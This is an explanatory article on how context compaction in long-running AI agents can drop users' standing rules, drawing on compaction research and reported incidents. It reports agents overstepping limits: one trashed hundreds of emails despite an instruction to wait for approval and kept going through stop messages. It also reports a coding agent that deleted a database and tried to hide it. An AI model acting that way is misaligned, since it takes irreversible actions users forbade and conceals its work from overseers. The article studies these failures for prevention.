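# Loss of safety instructions when long-running AI agents compact their context

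## What context compaction is and where an agent's rules are kept

Context compaction is a technique for keeping an AI agent running when its history exceeds what its language model can read at one time, as happens when an agent works for hours. The software around the model replaces the older part of the history with something much shorter, usually a summary that the model itself writes, and the agent continues from there. The user's instructions are part of that history, so the summary can leave out an instruction such as "don't delete anything until I confirm", and the model then works as if the user had never given it.

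### Tokens, the context window and the agent loop

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. This limit covers both input and output, according to Bolin (2026) in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Context windows have become large. The models tested in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) include GPT-5.3-Codex, with a window of 400,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with a million each.

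An agent fills that space because it works in a loop. The harness, which is the software that runs the model as an agent, combines its own instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. If the model responds with a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command on the user's computer, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt again. The loop stops when the model returns a final answer with no tool request.

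Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, follow a small job through this loop. A user asks Codex to fix an error in a file called main.py. On the first call, the model requests the contents of the file, and the harness adds them to the history. On the second, it requests a patch, and the harness applies the patch and adds the confirmation. On the third, it requests a run of the tests, and the long output pushes the history past the harness's threshold. The harness then has to compact the history before the next call, which could remove the decision about the fix, the details of the failed tests or the user's original request.

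The model retains nothing between calls. Apart from what it learned in training, anything that should affect its next step has to be in the text of that call, so Codex sends the entire conversation every time.

In *Automatic context compaction*, a tutorial from Anthropic (the company that makes the Claude models), Navid (2025) shows the growth on a small scale. An agent works through five customer-support tickets in seventeen calls, the first containing 1,732 tokens and the last 10,642. Real jobs are much bigger. According to Bolin, a Codex agent can make hundreds of tool calls in response to one user message. On two long tests, Salle and colleagues report averages of several hundred thousand tokens per run, which is more than many models' windows can hold. In ProgramBench, an agent rebuilds a program from its executable and documentation, and in PostTrainBench, it has ten hours to improve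 a small language model by further training.

### One compaction seen from outside

Anthropic's *Compaction overview* uses "compaction" to mean replacing the older turns of a conversation with a summary that Claude writes. Other developers use the word for any step that replaces older parts of an agent's history with something shorter, such as summarising them, cutting off the oldest messages (truncation) or clearing out old tool results. The component that does this is the compactor, and in most products it is the same model that does the agent's task.

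Most harnesses compact the history when it fills 90 to 95 per cent of the window. Some developers set the threshold lower because the quality of a model's answers falls as its input grows, an effect called context rot. A lower threshold makes compaction more frequent. When Salle and colleagues set it at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average. At 380,000 tokens, no model averaged more than two compactions per run. Anthropic notes that its coding agent, Claude Code, compacts in the same way with a million-token window, only later.

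Harnesses commonly keep the full transcript after compaction and could in principle write a new summary from it before every call. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that, at the rates for Claude Fable 5, a single 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history costs 13 dollars and takes about 26 minutes to write. So agents continue from the summary they have, and the next compaction works on a history in which that summary has already replaced everything before it.

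In Navid's support agent, for example, the opening user message lists the steps for each ticket (fetch it, classify it, search the help articles, set a priority, route it to a team, draft a reply, mark it complete). It also has a list headed "IMPORTANT RULES": handle one ticket at a time, finish all seven steps before the next ticket, continue until the queue is empty, process all five, and be thorough but efficient. The rest of the history is tool requests and results. At the seventh call the input reaches 5,026 tokens, just over the 5,000 threshold, which Navid deliberately set low. The harness finishes the pending tool calls and requests a summary.

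Compaction replaces fifteen messages with one block of text. The block describes the task in three sentences, then lists the two finished tickets with the customers' names and the agent's decision on each, some notes on the tools (the help articles have no category for shipping), and the next step, which is to fetch the third ticket. The following call, which includes this block, is 2,087 tokens long. The agent then completes the queue.

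The summary keeps "One at a time", the order of the seven steps and "until the queue is empty". It drops "Be thorough but efficient", but that loss doesn't matter. Every rule it keeps is also part of any sensible description of the job, and none of them forbids anything. The example is therefore weak evidence of what happens to a rule that only restricts what the agent does.

When Claude Code compacts a conversation, it notifies the user but does not show the summary in the terminal, according to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*.

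### The places where a rule can be kept

A standing rule is an instruction that limits how the agent may act for the rest of the session. It can be kept in any of seven places, and compaction affects them very differently.

| Place | Who writes the rule | What a typical compaction does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | The company that trains the model | Nothing |
| System message (the developer's opening instructions) | The developer of the harness or of the application | Usually nothing; the harness puts it at the front of every call |
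| Rule file, such as CLAUDE.md | The user or the user's team | Removes the copy in the history; the harness may load the file again |
| User message | The user, in the conversation | Puts the summary in its place, though some harnesses keep the first or the latest messages |
| Memory entry | The agent, in earlier sessions, or the organisation that runs it | Depends on whether the harness loads it again |
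| Tool result | Whoever wrote the document or page that the tool returned | Puts the summary in its place, or clears it even earlier |
| Permission settings | The user or an administrator | Nothing; software enforces them |

Chen (2026) tested four of these places in *Governance Decay*. He gave three models the same policy through different channels, compacted the history, and then asked the agent for something the policy forbids. The violation rate, the share of runs in which the agent does the forbidden thing, did not rise when the policy was in the system message. It rose by 50 percentage points when the policy was a user instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it was in a tool result. The system message result is unsurprising because the harness did not compact that message. The policy was identical throughout, so the differences come from where it was placed. The test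 covered only five policies, so the gaps among the three increases are weak evidence.

Chen's result on memory seems to conflict with how Claude Code works because "memory" means different things in the two cases. Claude Code keeps the agent's notes from earlier sessions on disk and reloads them after every compaction. Chen's memory entry was ordinary text in the history, and nothing reloaded it. A user therefore can't tell from the word "memory" alone whether a rule stored there will last.

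Whether a rule in a file survives compaction can also depend on where it is kept. Claude Code reloads the CLAUDE.md file in a project's main folder after compacting. A CLAUDE.md file in a subfolder, or a rule that applies only to certain file paths, enters the history when the agent reads a matching file. Anthropic warns that compaction removes these rules and that they come back only when the agent next reads a matching file.

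The details of the harness matter most for rules in user messages. In OpenCode, the open-source harness that Salle and colleagues used, the model continues with the system message, the summary and an instruction to go on, but without the user's opening message. *RECAP* (2026), a method for training agents to work across compactions, keeps the original task prompt word for word beside the summary, together with the agent's last step. This keeps a rule in the first message, but a rule that the user adds later is lost unless the summary includes it.

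In OpenAI's interface, each message has a role, and the model should give most weight to system messages, then to developer messages, then to the user's. This order determines which of two conflicting instructions in the context takes priority, but it has no effect on an instruction that is no longer in the context.

Unlike the rest, permission settings do not depend on the model reading anything. Codex can confine commands to certain folders (a sandbox) and can require the user's approval before it runs one. It also describes these limits to the model in a message, but they hold even if the message is missing. Bolin points out that the sandbox applies only to Codex's own command tool, and that tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own restrictions. Claude Code similarly has hooks, small programs that run automatically when the agent uses a tool. Hooks run as code outside the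 context, so compaction does not affect them.

### Standing rules, task goals, and two kinds of rule

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave an agent a request that contains both a goal and a standing rule. They modelled it on a reported case from February 2026 in which an agent deleted a user's email. The agent was to go through a whole inbox and suggest what to delete, but "don't act until I tell you to". The goal is to produce a list of suggestions, and the rule is to wait for permission. Removing the rule would leave the goal unchanged but alter which actions are acceptable in pursuing it. The agent is done with the goal once the list is complete, while the rule holds until the user changes it, withdraws it or gives the go-ahead.

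Wang and colleagues call such instructions side constraints, a term that also covers preferences such as "Use metric units" or a particular format for replies. Breaking one of these preferences is a nuisance, but wrongly deleting email is harder to put right. The deletion tool in their experiment had no approval step of its own, so the user's instruction was the only safeguard against unwanted deletions.

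In one published session, the user asks for a list, but the summary leaves out the instruction to wait for permission and describes the job as deleting promotional and spam mail. A scripted message then tells the agent to continue, and it deletes ten emails. The summary would look fine to anyone who checked only whether the work could go on, because it gives a task and a next step.

Chen also distinguishes soft rules from hard norms. A soft rule is specific to one user or organisation, such as sending email only to addresses inside the company, making no purchase above 100 dollars, or changing databases only in one approved region. A hard norm is one that the model tends to respect from training even if its text is lost or was never stated, such as the norms against destroying a production database, reading someone's private login key, disclosing a customer's social security number and switching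 off a security log.

The actions a soft rule forbids would be ordinary without the rule. Emailing a contract to an outside lawyer is helpful in most companies, and a model has no reason to refuse unless it can read that this company forbids it. "Don't delete until I confirm" is also a soft rule, because many people want an email assistant to clear out old newsletters. Models are also trained to follow hard norms, so some protection remains after the written rule is gone. How much remains has to be measured, because training produces a tendency to comply, not a guarantee.

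The inbox rule was therefore poorly protected. It was a soft rule that the user had typed into the conversation, with no file or permission setting to back it up. The rules in ProgramBench, which forbid the agent to copy the original program or go online for its source code, are in the same position under OpenCode. Salle and colleagues note that they remain in the context only if the summary restates them. A coding agent can recover much of what a summary leaves out by reopening its files, but an instruction given only in chat is not in those files. This raises the questions of how often a summary keeps a rule that exists only in the compacted history, and what the agent does when the rule is lost.

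## How compaction was designed to keep the task going, 2023 to 2025

Between 2023 and 2025, developers worked out most of the compaction methods that agents now use. They needed them because an agent stopped when its history filled the context window, and until then each step cost more than the last. They judged a method by whether the agent still finished its task and how many tokens it used. None of the main works from those years measured whether a standing rule survived compaction. Whether a rule survived was a side effect of the method, and it varies a great deal between methods.

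### MemGPT and the rolling summary

Context windows were small in 2023. GPT-4 had room for about 8,000 tokens at its release, which *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders et al., 2023) estimates to be roughly 140 chat messages. The MemGPT system borrows a technique from operating systems, which move data between memory and disk so that a program can use more data than fits in memory. It divides the model's prompt into fixed system instructions, a small block of notes that the model can edit only through function calls, and a queue of messages and tool results. The first item in the queue is a summary of everything already removed from it.

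When the prompt fills a set share of the context window, for example 70 per cent, the software adds a warning to the queue. The model can then copy important information into its notes or an outside database. When the window is full, the software removes enough of the oldest messages to free about half of it, and the model writes a new summary from the old one and the removed messages. The full messages remain in a database that the model can search.

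A rule in the first user message would be among the first things to leave the queue. It could reach the model through the summary or the notes, but only if the model had included it there in time. A search could also retrieve it, if something prompted the model to look.

Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT's memory by asking questions about earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 answered 32.1 per cent correctly with only a summary of those sessions, and 92.5 per cent correctly with MemGPT, which could search the full record. But each question referred explicitly to an earlier conversation, which cued the model to look back. An agent about to delete an email gets no such cue. The other tests covered opening lines for new conversations and questions about long documents, so the high scores are not evidence that MemGPT preserves rules.

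### Cutting the history without a summary

The simplest method is to keep the most recent turns and delete the rest. If the harness treats the user's first message as an ordinary part of the history, a rule in that message is deleted once enough newer turns arrive. Phrasing the rule more forcefully would not help, because no model decides which turns to delete.

Truncation also hurts task performance. *ACON* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as those for payments, music and notes. GPT-4.1 scored 56.0 per cent with its full history and 45.8 per cent when the harness kept only recent interactions. On the hardest tasks, its score fell from 39.7 to 15.9 per cent.

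Many harnesses keep the opening prompt and the last few turns and compact only the middle of the history. A rule in the first user message then stays word for word, as in *RECAP*, but whether a rule added later survives depends on how the harness compacts the middle.

Another option is to remove only old tool results. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that tool results made up about 84 per cent of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. Their method, observation masking, replaces a turn's tool result with a short placeholder once the turn is more than $M$ turns back. With $M$ set to 10, an agent at turn 31 sees the results of turns 21 to 30 in full. For turns 1 to 20 it sees its own reasoning and tool requests, with a note such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity" in place of each result. User messages, and any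 rules in them, stay unchanged. Rules that arrived in a tool result can be lost, for example when the agent opened a file of company policy. The agent can still see that it opened the file and could open it again, but it might not think to.

Masking slows the growth of the history but doesn't stop it, so a long-running agent eventually needs another method as well. For this reason, the pruning method that Salle and colleagues tested in OpenCode works alongside summaries. After each turn, the harness goes backwards through the history and keeps the latest exchange and about 40,000 tokens of recent tool output. It clears older output only if that would free at least 20,000 tokens.

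In September 2025, Anthropic added automatic clearing of old tool calls and results to its developer platform. According to *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*, clearing alone improved performance on an internal set of search tasks by 29 per cent, and clearing combined with a tool that lets the agent keep notes in files improved it by 39 per cent. In a web search test of 100 turns, clearing cut token use by 84 per cent and let agents finish jobs that would otherwise have run out of context. The announcement does not define the performance measure or describe the tasks, and it gives no figure for instructions kept or lost.

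Token-level compression deletes individual tokens within messages. In LLMLingua, the example that Kang and colleagues tested, a small language model selects which of the original tokens to keep. If the model kept "delete" but dropped "do not", a prohibition would read as permission. Kang and colleagues did not test for this, but they found that the method scored 39.3 per cent on AppWorld, below simple truncation.

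| Method | Rule in the first user message | Rule in a later user message | Rule in a tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only recent turns | Deleted early | Deleted later | Deleted later |
| Keep the first message and recent turns, summarise the middle | Kept word for word | Depends on the summary | Depends on the summary |
| Clear old tool results | Kept word for word | Kept word for word | Removed, though the agent may be able to fetch it again |
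| Token-level compression of the history | May lose words | May lose words | May lose words |
| Summarise the whole history | Depends on the summary | Depends on the summary | Depends on the summary |

### Summaries written by a model

Lindenbauer and colleagues also tested summaries, using a slightly changed version of the prompt from OpenHands, another open-source coding agent. After 31 turns, their harness sends the user's original prompt and turns 1 to 21 to a model to summarise. The agent continues with the system message, the user's prompt, the summary and turns 22 to 31. After another 21 turns, the harness summarises again, but this time the summariser receives the previous summary and turns 22 to 42, and not the user's prompt.

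This design keeps the user's prompt in the agent's context, so the rules in it aren't lost even if the summaries omit them. Salle and colleagues point out that this was true of both methods in the study. In OpenCode, the summary replaces the user's prompt as well, so a rule stays in context only if each successive summary includes it.

The study compared masking and summaries on 500 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. In most setups, both methods cut the cost by about half or more. Qwen3-Coder 480B solved 53.4 per cent of the tasks with its full history, at 1.29 dollars each. It solved 54.8 per cent with masking, at 61 cents, and 53.8 per cent with summaries, at 64 cents. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on did worse with both methods, falling from 40.4 per cent to 36.4 with masking and 31.4 with summaries. Lindenbauer and colleagues infer that recent context is often enough for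 a coding agent. This finding about fixing bugs may not apply to standing rules, which are usually among the oldest context.

The study also found that summaries made agents run for longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. The suggested explanation is that summaries may hide signs of failure that would otherwise have led the agent to stop. The study doesn't test this explanation directly, but if it's right, summaries can hide other reasons to stop besides rules.

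### When compaction starts and what the prompts request

Developers have set the trigger for compaction in different ways. Will Larson's *Building an internal agent* describes a company's own agent that compacts when its window is 80 per cent full, somewhat earlier than the 90 to 95 per cent common in coding products. Lindenbauer and colleagues counted turns. Kang and colleagues compressed the history once it passed 4,096 tokens and any single tool result over 1,024, because lower thresholds hurt accuracy and higher ones saved less. All of these triggers depend on size, so compaction can happen at any point in the work, including between the user's instruction to wait and the action it applied to.

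The summary prompts are mostly written to produce a progress report. The one that Lindenbauer and colleagues used begins with a heading for "essential user requirements, goals, and clarifications in concise form". The other headings are for completed work, pending work, the current state, file paths, failing tests, code changes, dependencies and the state of version control. In the prompt's sample summary, the entry for the user is "Fix FITS card float representation issue". This entry states a goal but no restrictions, and a model that follows the sample closely would write the same kind of entry.

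*Effective context engineering for AI agents* (Anthropic, 2025) says that Claude Code's summary preserves architectural decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and that the agent continues with that summary and the five files it used most recently. Anthropic advises developers to adjust a compaction prompt until it captures everything relevant, and only then to cut what is superfluous. It warns that aggressive compaction can lose "subtle but critical context" whose importance becomes clear only later. A prohibition fits that description, since it has no visible effect until the agent is about to do what it forbids.

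Some prompts do mention constraints. One of the six items in OpenCode's prompt is "key user requests, constraints, or preferences that should persist". Salle and colleagues found in October 2026 that rules went missing anyway. Other designs have no obvious place for a rule. *MemGym* (2026), a test environment for agent memory, includes a structured summary with 17 fields for the model to fill in, such as the current objective, files inspected, remaining steps and key decisions. None of the fields is for things the user has forbidden. A model could write a rule under "key decisions" or "blockers", but it would have to do so without being asked.

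Larson took his prompt from a Reddit post that purportedly showed Claude Code's. He writes that it "isn't particularly special, it just already exists and seems pretty good". His agent also saves the old context to a file so it can look up what the summary left out. Like the search in MemGPT, this helps only if the agent suspects that something is missing.

Even when a summary keeps a rule, the model may also stop treating it as an instruction. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reproduces the text that a system called Hermes puts before every summary. The text describes the summary as background, "NOT as active instructions", and directs the model to respond only to the latest user message after the summary. This is there to stop the agent from carrying out old requests again. But it makes no exception for instructions that were meant to last, so "don't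 delete anything until I confirm" would reach the model labelled as background.

### Tuning the compactor to finish tasks

ACON went further than the earlier methods, because Kang and colleagues made the compactor itself something to optimise. They state the objective as

$$\max_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_T)\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[C(H')\big], \quad \lambda \ge 0$$

where $\psi$ stands for the compressing model and its written guideline, $R(s_T)$ is the reward for the state in which the task ends, $C(H')$ is the cost of the compressed context, and $\lambda$ sets how much that cost matters. A standing rule counts for something here only if breaking it lowers the reward.

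The method changes the compression guideline and leaves the model as it is. It first runs the agent on training tasks with and without compression, and collects the tasks that the agent completes only without compression. For each of these tasks, another model compares the two contexts and describes what the compressed one was missing, and its comments are used to revise the guideline. In an optional second step to save tokens, a model looks at runs that succeeded with compression, reports which information the agent used, and revises the guideline to produce shorter contexts.

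Each step could overlook a rule. In the first, a lost rule is flagged only if the benchmark counts the resulting breach as a failure. In the second, a prohibition that the agent never came close to breaking would look like unused information. ACON could therefore teach a compactor to leave rules out, although Kang and colleagues did not measure whether it does.

With a guideline tuned in both steps, GPT-4.1 scored 56.5 per cent on AppWorld, against 43.5 per cent with a general instruction to compress and 56.0 per cent with the full history. Its largest context was about a quarter smaller than without compression. On the hardest tasks, though, it scored 30.2 per cent, against 39.7 without compression. The same model wrote the summaries throughout, so the 13-point gain over the general instruction came only from the guideline's wording. Developers could presumably also tune a guideline to keep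 rules, but they would need a score that falls when a summary drops a rule.

### The arithmetic of a short rule

Suppose a user states a rule in 47 tokens, which is two or three sentences. The history grows to 100,000 tokens, and the compactor reduces it to a summary of 1,000. If every part of the history shrank in proportion, the rule's share would be

$$47 \times \frac{1{,}000}{100{,}000} = 0.47 \text{ tokens.}$$

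If the summary gave the rule the same share of space it had in the history, the rule would get about half a token, which is too little to express it. Keeping the rule in full would take 4.7 per cent of the summary, a hundred times its share of the history. Even a ten-token version would take 1 per cent, about 21 times its share. So the rule survives only if the compactor singles it out.

The same is true of any short item, such as the name of the file the agent is editing. But that name is likely to appear in dozens of tool requests, and the agent needs it for the next step. The user usually states a rule once, near the start. If the agent has been obeying the rule, it may not appear in the history again.

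Repeated summaries make this harder. If each summary kept the rule with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that it survived ten of them would be $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent. Independence is a crude assumption, since a rule with a prominent place in the first summary may be easier to keep in the second. Still, a compactor that usually keeps the rule in a single summary can be likely to lose it over a long session.

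### The task-continuity hypothesis

This history suggests why summaries lose rules. Salle and colleagues later proposed the same explanation, that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and that constraints are needed "only to continue correctly". An agent sorting an inbox can't continue without knowing which messages it has read, but it can continue without knowing that it must ask before deleting them.

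The design history supports this only in part. It shows that developers built and tuned compaction to help agents finish tasks, and it explains why their tests would not have revealed a missing rule, but it doesn't show what a model does when it writes a summary. Companies also train models to follow users' instructions, so a model might recognise a prohibition and restate it without being prompted.

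If the hypothesis is right, summaries should keep what the agent is building more often than what it must not touch, even when the two are equally short. The agent's task score should hold up while its rules disappear. Rules that describe how to do the next step, like "one at a time" in Navid's support agent, should be kept more often than rules that only forbid something.

The loss of safety instructions may have simpler explanations. The compaction prompt may never have mentioned constraints, in which case a better prompt would solve most of the problem. Or the compactor may overlook short passages from much earlier in the history, whatever they contain. Telling these explanations apart requires an experiment that places a known rule in the history, compacts the history, and checks both the summary and the agent's next actions. Researchers began running such experiments in 2026.

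## The deleted inbox of February 2026 and other reported cases

The best-known case of an agent losing a standing rule came shortly before those experiments. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, Director of Alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted on X that an AI agent had deleted mail from her inbox although she had told it to wait for her approval. She blamed compaction. The post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026). Wang and colleagues later re-created the case in the laboratory.

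### From a test inbox to the real one

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. She ran it on a Mac mini and messaged it from her phone. She had first tried it on a small "toy" inbox. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as writing that she became overconfident because the workflow had worked on that inbox for weeks.

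She then gave the agent her real inbox, which was much larger. She wrote "Check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete" and added "don't action until I tell you to". She said "too" because the agent was already archiving old mail in some of her other accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

Willison (2026), a software developer who quoted Yue's posts on his blog the same day, also transcribed her screenshots of what came next. They show the agent running one command after another on the mailbox. Its comments in the commands describe a plan to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", apart from a "keep list", and to "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., Yue asked the agent what it was doing and then told it three times to stop. The commands continued, so she ran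 to the Mac mini and killed the processes.

Yue's explanation was that her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", and that the compaction lost her original instruction.

Afterwards, she asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act without approval. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reproduces the reply, which begins "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." The agent wrote that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails without first showing her a plan. It had also added the rule "show the plan, get explicit approval, then execute" to MEMORY.md, one of the files OpenClaw loads into the context.

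The figure of "hundreds" comes from that reply, and some retellings describe a larger loss. Ahmed quotes Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, telling an industry conference that the agent "deleted her entire inbox". AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), which lists a single Business Insider article as its report, describes the agent only as attempting to delete emails. The agent's comments refer to trashing mail, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover much of it.

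### The evidence that compaction was the cause

The screenshots are good evidence that the agent ran deletion commands and that Yue's messages didn't stop it. They don't show the compaction or the summary. The only source for those is Yue's own post, which the press coverage repeats.

Her explanation fits how OpenClaw worked. The closest thing to a maintainer's account is *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, a guide by VelvetShark, who claims to be a maintainer of the code. When the context nears its limit, OpenClaw summarises the older conversation, leaves roughly the last 20,000 tokens as they are, and reloads files such as AGENTS.md and MEMORY.md from disk. VelvetShark writes that Yue gave her instruction in chat and never saved it to a file. A long series of mailbox searches would push it out of the last 20,000 tokens, so it would survive compaction only if the summary included it.

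OpenClaw had a safeguard against this, which VelvetShark calls the memory flush. Shortly before compaction, the harness gives the model an extra turn, hidden from the user, in which to write lasting notes to disk. With a window of 200,000 tokens, the default reserve of 20,000 and a margin of 4,000, the flush starts at

$$200{,}000 - 20{,}000 - 4{,}000 = 176{,}000 \text{ tokens.}$$

A single large tool result can push the history past that point and over the limit in one step. OpenClaw then compacts everything at once, without a flush. This could plausibly happen to an agent reading thousands of emails.

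Even if the flush had worked, the agent might still have lost the rule. The flush writes notes to a dated log, which OpenClaw doesn't put back into the context after compacting. The agent has to search the log, and here it would have had no cue to do so. MemGPT's database has the same weakness.

VelvetShark based the guide on public documentation, GitHub issues and personal use of the software, without Yue's logs, so it shows only that her explanation is plausible. No session logs, full transcript or developers' post-mortem are public, according to *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, an article on the case. The article is unreliable on some details. For example, it misdates Yue's post to 20 February and says she encouraged the agent to be proactive, although she wrote that she had removed such instructions.

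OpenClaw keeps the full transcript on disk after a compaction, so Yue could probably have checked on her Mac mini whether the summary left out her instruction to wait. If the summary left it out, she was right. Otherwise, the agent broke a rule it could still read, and compaction was at most part of the cause. She may have checked this before she posted, but her posts don't include the summary.

There are other possible causes. Someone on X suggested that Yue's files told the agent to be proactive. She replied that she had deleted every such instruction she could find, but added, "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet." A leftover line would make compaction more dangerous because OpenClaw would reload it from its file every time, while the instruction to wait, which was only in the chat, could disappear.

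Another possible cause is the agent's work on the other accounts, where Yue had apparently let it archive mail without asking about each message. A summary that merged everything into one job, such as "clear old mail from all accounts", would extend that permission to the one inbox where she had withheld it. The comments in the agent's commands are consistent with such a summary, but a model could also confuse the accounts with the full history in its context.

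The agent's reply, "Yes, I remember," is poor evidence of whether its context contained the rule while it was deleting mail. Yue's question restated the rule, so the model could have given that reply without any other trace of it. The reply is therefore compatible with her explanation that the agent had lost the rule, though the rule may also have been in the context all along.

Compaction is still the most likely explanation. The instruction was in the part of the history that OpenClaw summarises, the inbox was large, and the agent switched from making suggestions to deleting emails. But this is a competent user's diagnosis of her own system, and nobody has published a check of it.

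### Why the stop messages did not work

Yue's messages failed for a separate reason, probably the way OpenClaw recognised commands to abort a run. At the time, it accepted only `/stop` or a message consisting entirely of one of the words stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt, in capitals or lower case. "Stop don't do anything" has other words after "stop", so it didn't count as an abort command.

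The code change *OpenClaw's fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows the old list of stop phrases and adds fourteen. According to its notes (OpenClaw, 2026), release 2026.2.24 adds "do not do that" and stop words in several other languages. The table compares what Yue typed with each version of the list.

| Time | Message | Old list | After the code change | Release 2026.2.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
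| 6:00 | "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| 6:01 | "Do not do that" | No effect | No effect | Aborts the run |
| 6:02 | "Stop don't do anything" | No effect | Aborts the run | Aborts the run |
| 6:03 | "STOP OPENCLAW" | No effect | Aborts the run | Aborts the run |

Neither document names Yue, and it is unclear which version she was running. But all three of her stop messages are now on the list, and developers are unlikely to have come up with "stop don't do anything" on their own. The release number also matches the day after her post. Together, these details are strong circumstantial evidence that her messages failed because of the old list.

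OpenClaw treated any message that wasn't on the list as ordinary conversation. According to *Streaming Responsiveness & Queue Mode*, a user's notes on configuring OpenClaw, the default setting was "collect", under which the harness held new messages until the current run had finished and then passed them to the model as a batch. A run can include many tool calls, and the user could not redirect the agent partway through. If Yue had this setting, the model never received her messages while it was deleting her mail, so it was not defying her. OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, a later page of the official documentation, gives a different default, in which the harness tries to pass a new message into the active run.

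This failure didn't depend on compaction, because the messages never matched the list and an agent with its full history would also have kept going. A plain "stop" would probably have ended the run. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told Yue this, but she had no particular reason to know it beforehand. Most people who see an agent deleting their mail will type a sentence, and the longer list only partly allows for this, since it still requires an exact match.

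The release addressed the stop messages, but its notes list no change to how a summary treats what the user has said. The notes mention a mode in which OpenClaw requests approval for commands that aren't on an approved list. Yue's agent was running the kind of commands this mode covers, so such a setting could have stopped the deletions whatever the summary contained. The agent ran the mail commands without asking her, so either the mode was off or her settings already allowed them.

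### Other cases that people attribute to compaction

OpenClaw users have also complained on GitHub about losing days of an agent's context to compaction without notice, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. These complaints support the claim that OpenClaw's summaries left out a lot, but the newspaper doesn't report that any of these users had set a rule that the agent then broke.

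*Context Loss and How to Prevent It*, an account by a Claude Code user, describes a broken rule. The user was converting a large codebase to async/await, a newer style of writing code that waits for slow operations. Early in the session, the user told the agent to use that style throughout, wrap the older functions in a particular way, and keep the functions' original signatures. After dozens of files, Claude Code compacted the conversation. The user then asked the agent to add the convention to CLAUDE.md, which it did correctly. But in the last batch of files, it wrote chains of `.then()` calls, an older style that the convention excluded.

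This case is weak evidence for a lost rule. The user blames the compaction, but the order of events makes that doubtful. The agent had just written the convention into CLAUDE.md, so the text was in its recent history when it broke the rule. The account includes a guess that the summary read something like "User established async patterns — convention added to CLAUDE.md", but that can't be right, because the compaction described came before the agent edited the file. Perhaps the summary described the remaining work in a way that pointed to the older style, or perhaps the agent failed to apply a rule it had in front of it. The consequences were also mild, because a text search for `.then(` finds every violation.

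Reports on Yue's case often mention other agents that did damage. The Daily Star cites Chris Boyd, a software engineer who gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account. Bloomberg News reported that the agent sent more than 500 unsolicited messages. The Daily Star's short account mentions no prohibition from Boyd and no compaction, so it reads as a case of an agent with too much access.

Windows Central cites a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a company's database (the article calls it a code base) during a 12-day experiment and then tried to hide what it had done. The article doesn't mention compaction. The incident would count as a lost rule only if the user had forbidden the deletion and that instruction was no longer in the agent's context when it deleted the database. If the instruction was still there, the agent disobeyed text it could read,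 and a better summary would not have helped. The article doesn't give enough detail to tell which happened, so the incident is neither a clear case of a lost rule nor a clear counterexample.

| Case | Rule | Where the user had put it | What the agent did | Evidence that compaction was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue, OpenClaw | Suggest changes, but wait for approval | Chat | Trashed and archived hundreds of emails | Moderate: her own diagnosis, consistent with the software's design, with no published summary |
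| Code conversion, Claude Code | Use one coding style throughout | Chat, then also CLAUDE.md | Used the older style in the last files | Weak: the agent had just written the rule down |
| Complaints on GitHub, OpenClaw | None reported | Not applicable | Lost days of context | Users name compaction, but the report mentions no broken rule |
| Boyd, OpenClaw | None reported | Not applicable | Sent over 500 messages | None |
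| Replit's coding agent | Not stated in the report | Not stated | Deleted a company's database | None |

### What incident reports cannot show

These reports don't show how often compaction leads to a broken rule. Calculating that would require the number of sessions in which a user set a rule and the harness compacted the history, and nobody who posts about a bad experience has that number. Some reports also get far more attention than others. Yue's post, for example, spread partly because of her job. Incident reports miss every breach that the user never noticed. They also miss every lost rule that the agent never went on to break, even though the summary was just as faulty.

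Misattribution has the opposite effect. Claude Code doesn't show its summaries in the terminal, so users know that something was cut but not what. They can easily blame the cut for anything the agent does wrong afterwards, as the user with the coding convention did.

A report also can't show what the agent would have done without compaction. Yue's weeks with the toy inbox are the nearest thing to a comparison, since the agent followed the same workflow there without trouble. But besides being less likely to trigger compaction, a small inbox has a shorter history, keeps the instruction closer to the action, and contains less old mail that could prompt a bulk operation. The test also never reached compaction, which she believes caused the failure, so weeks of success told her very little about the real inbox.

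A proper comparison needs an uncompacted copy of the same history as a control. Both copies have to get the same next request many times, since a model's answers vary from run to run. A rule 150,000 tokens back in an intact history may already have lost some of its influence on the model, in which case some of the deletions would have happened even without compaction.

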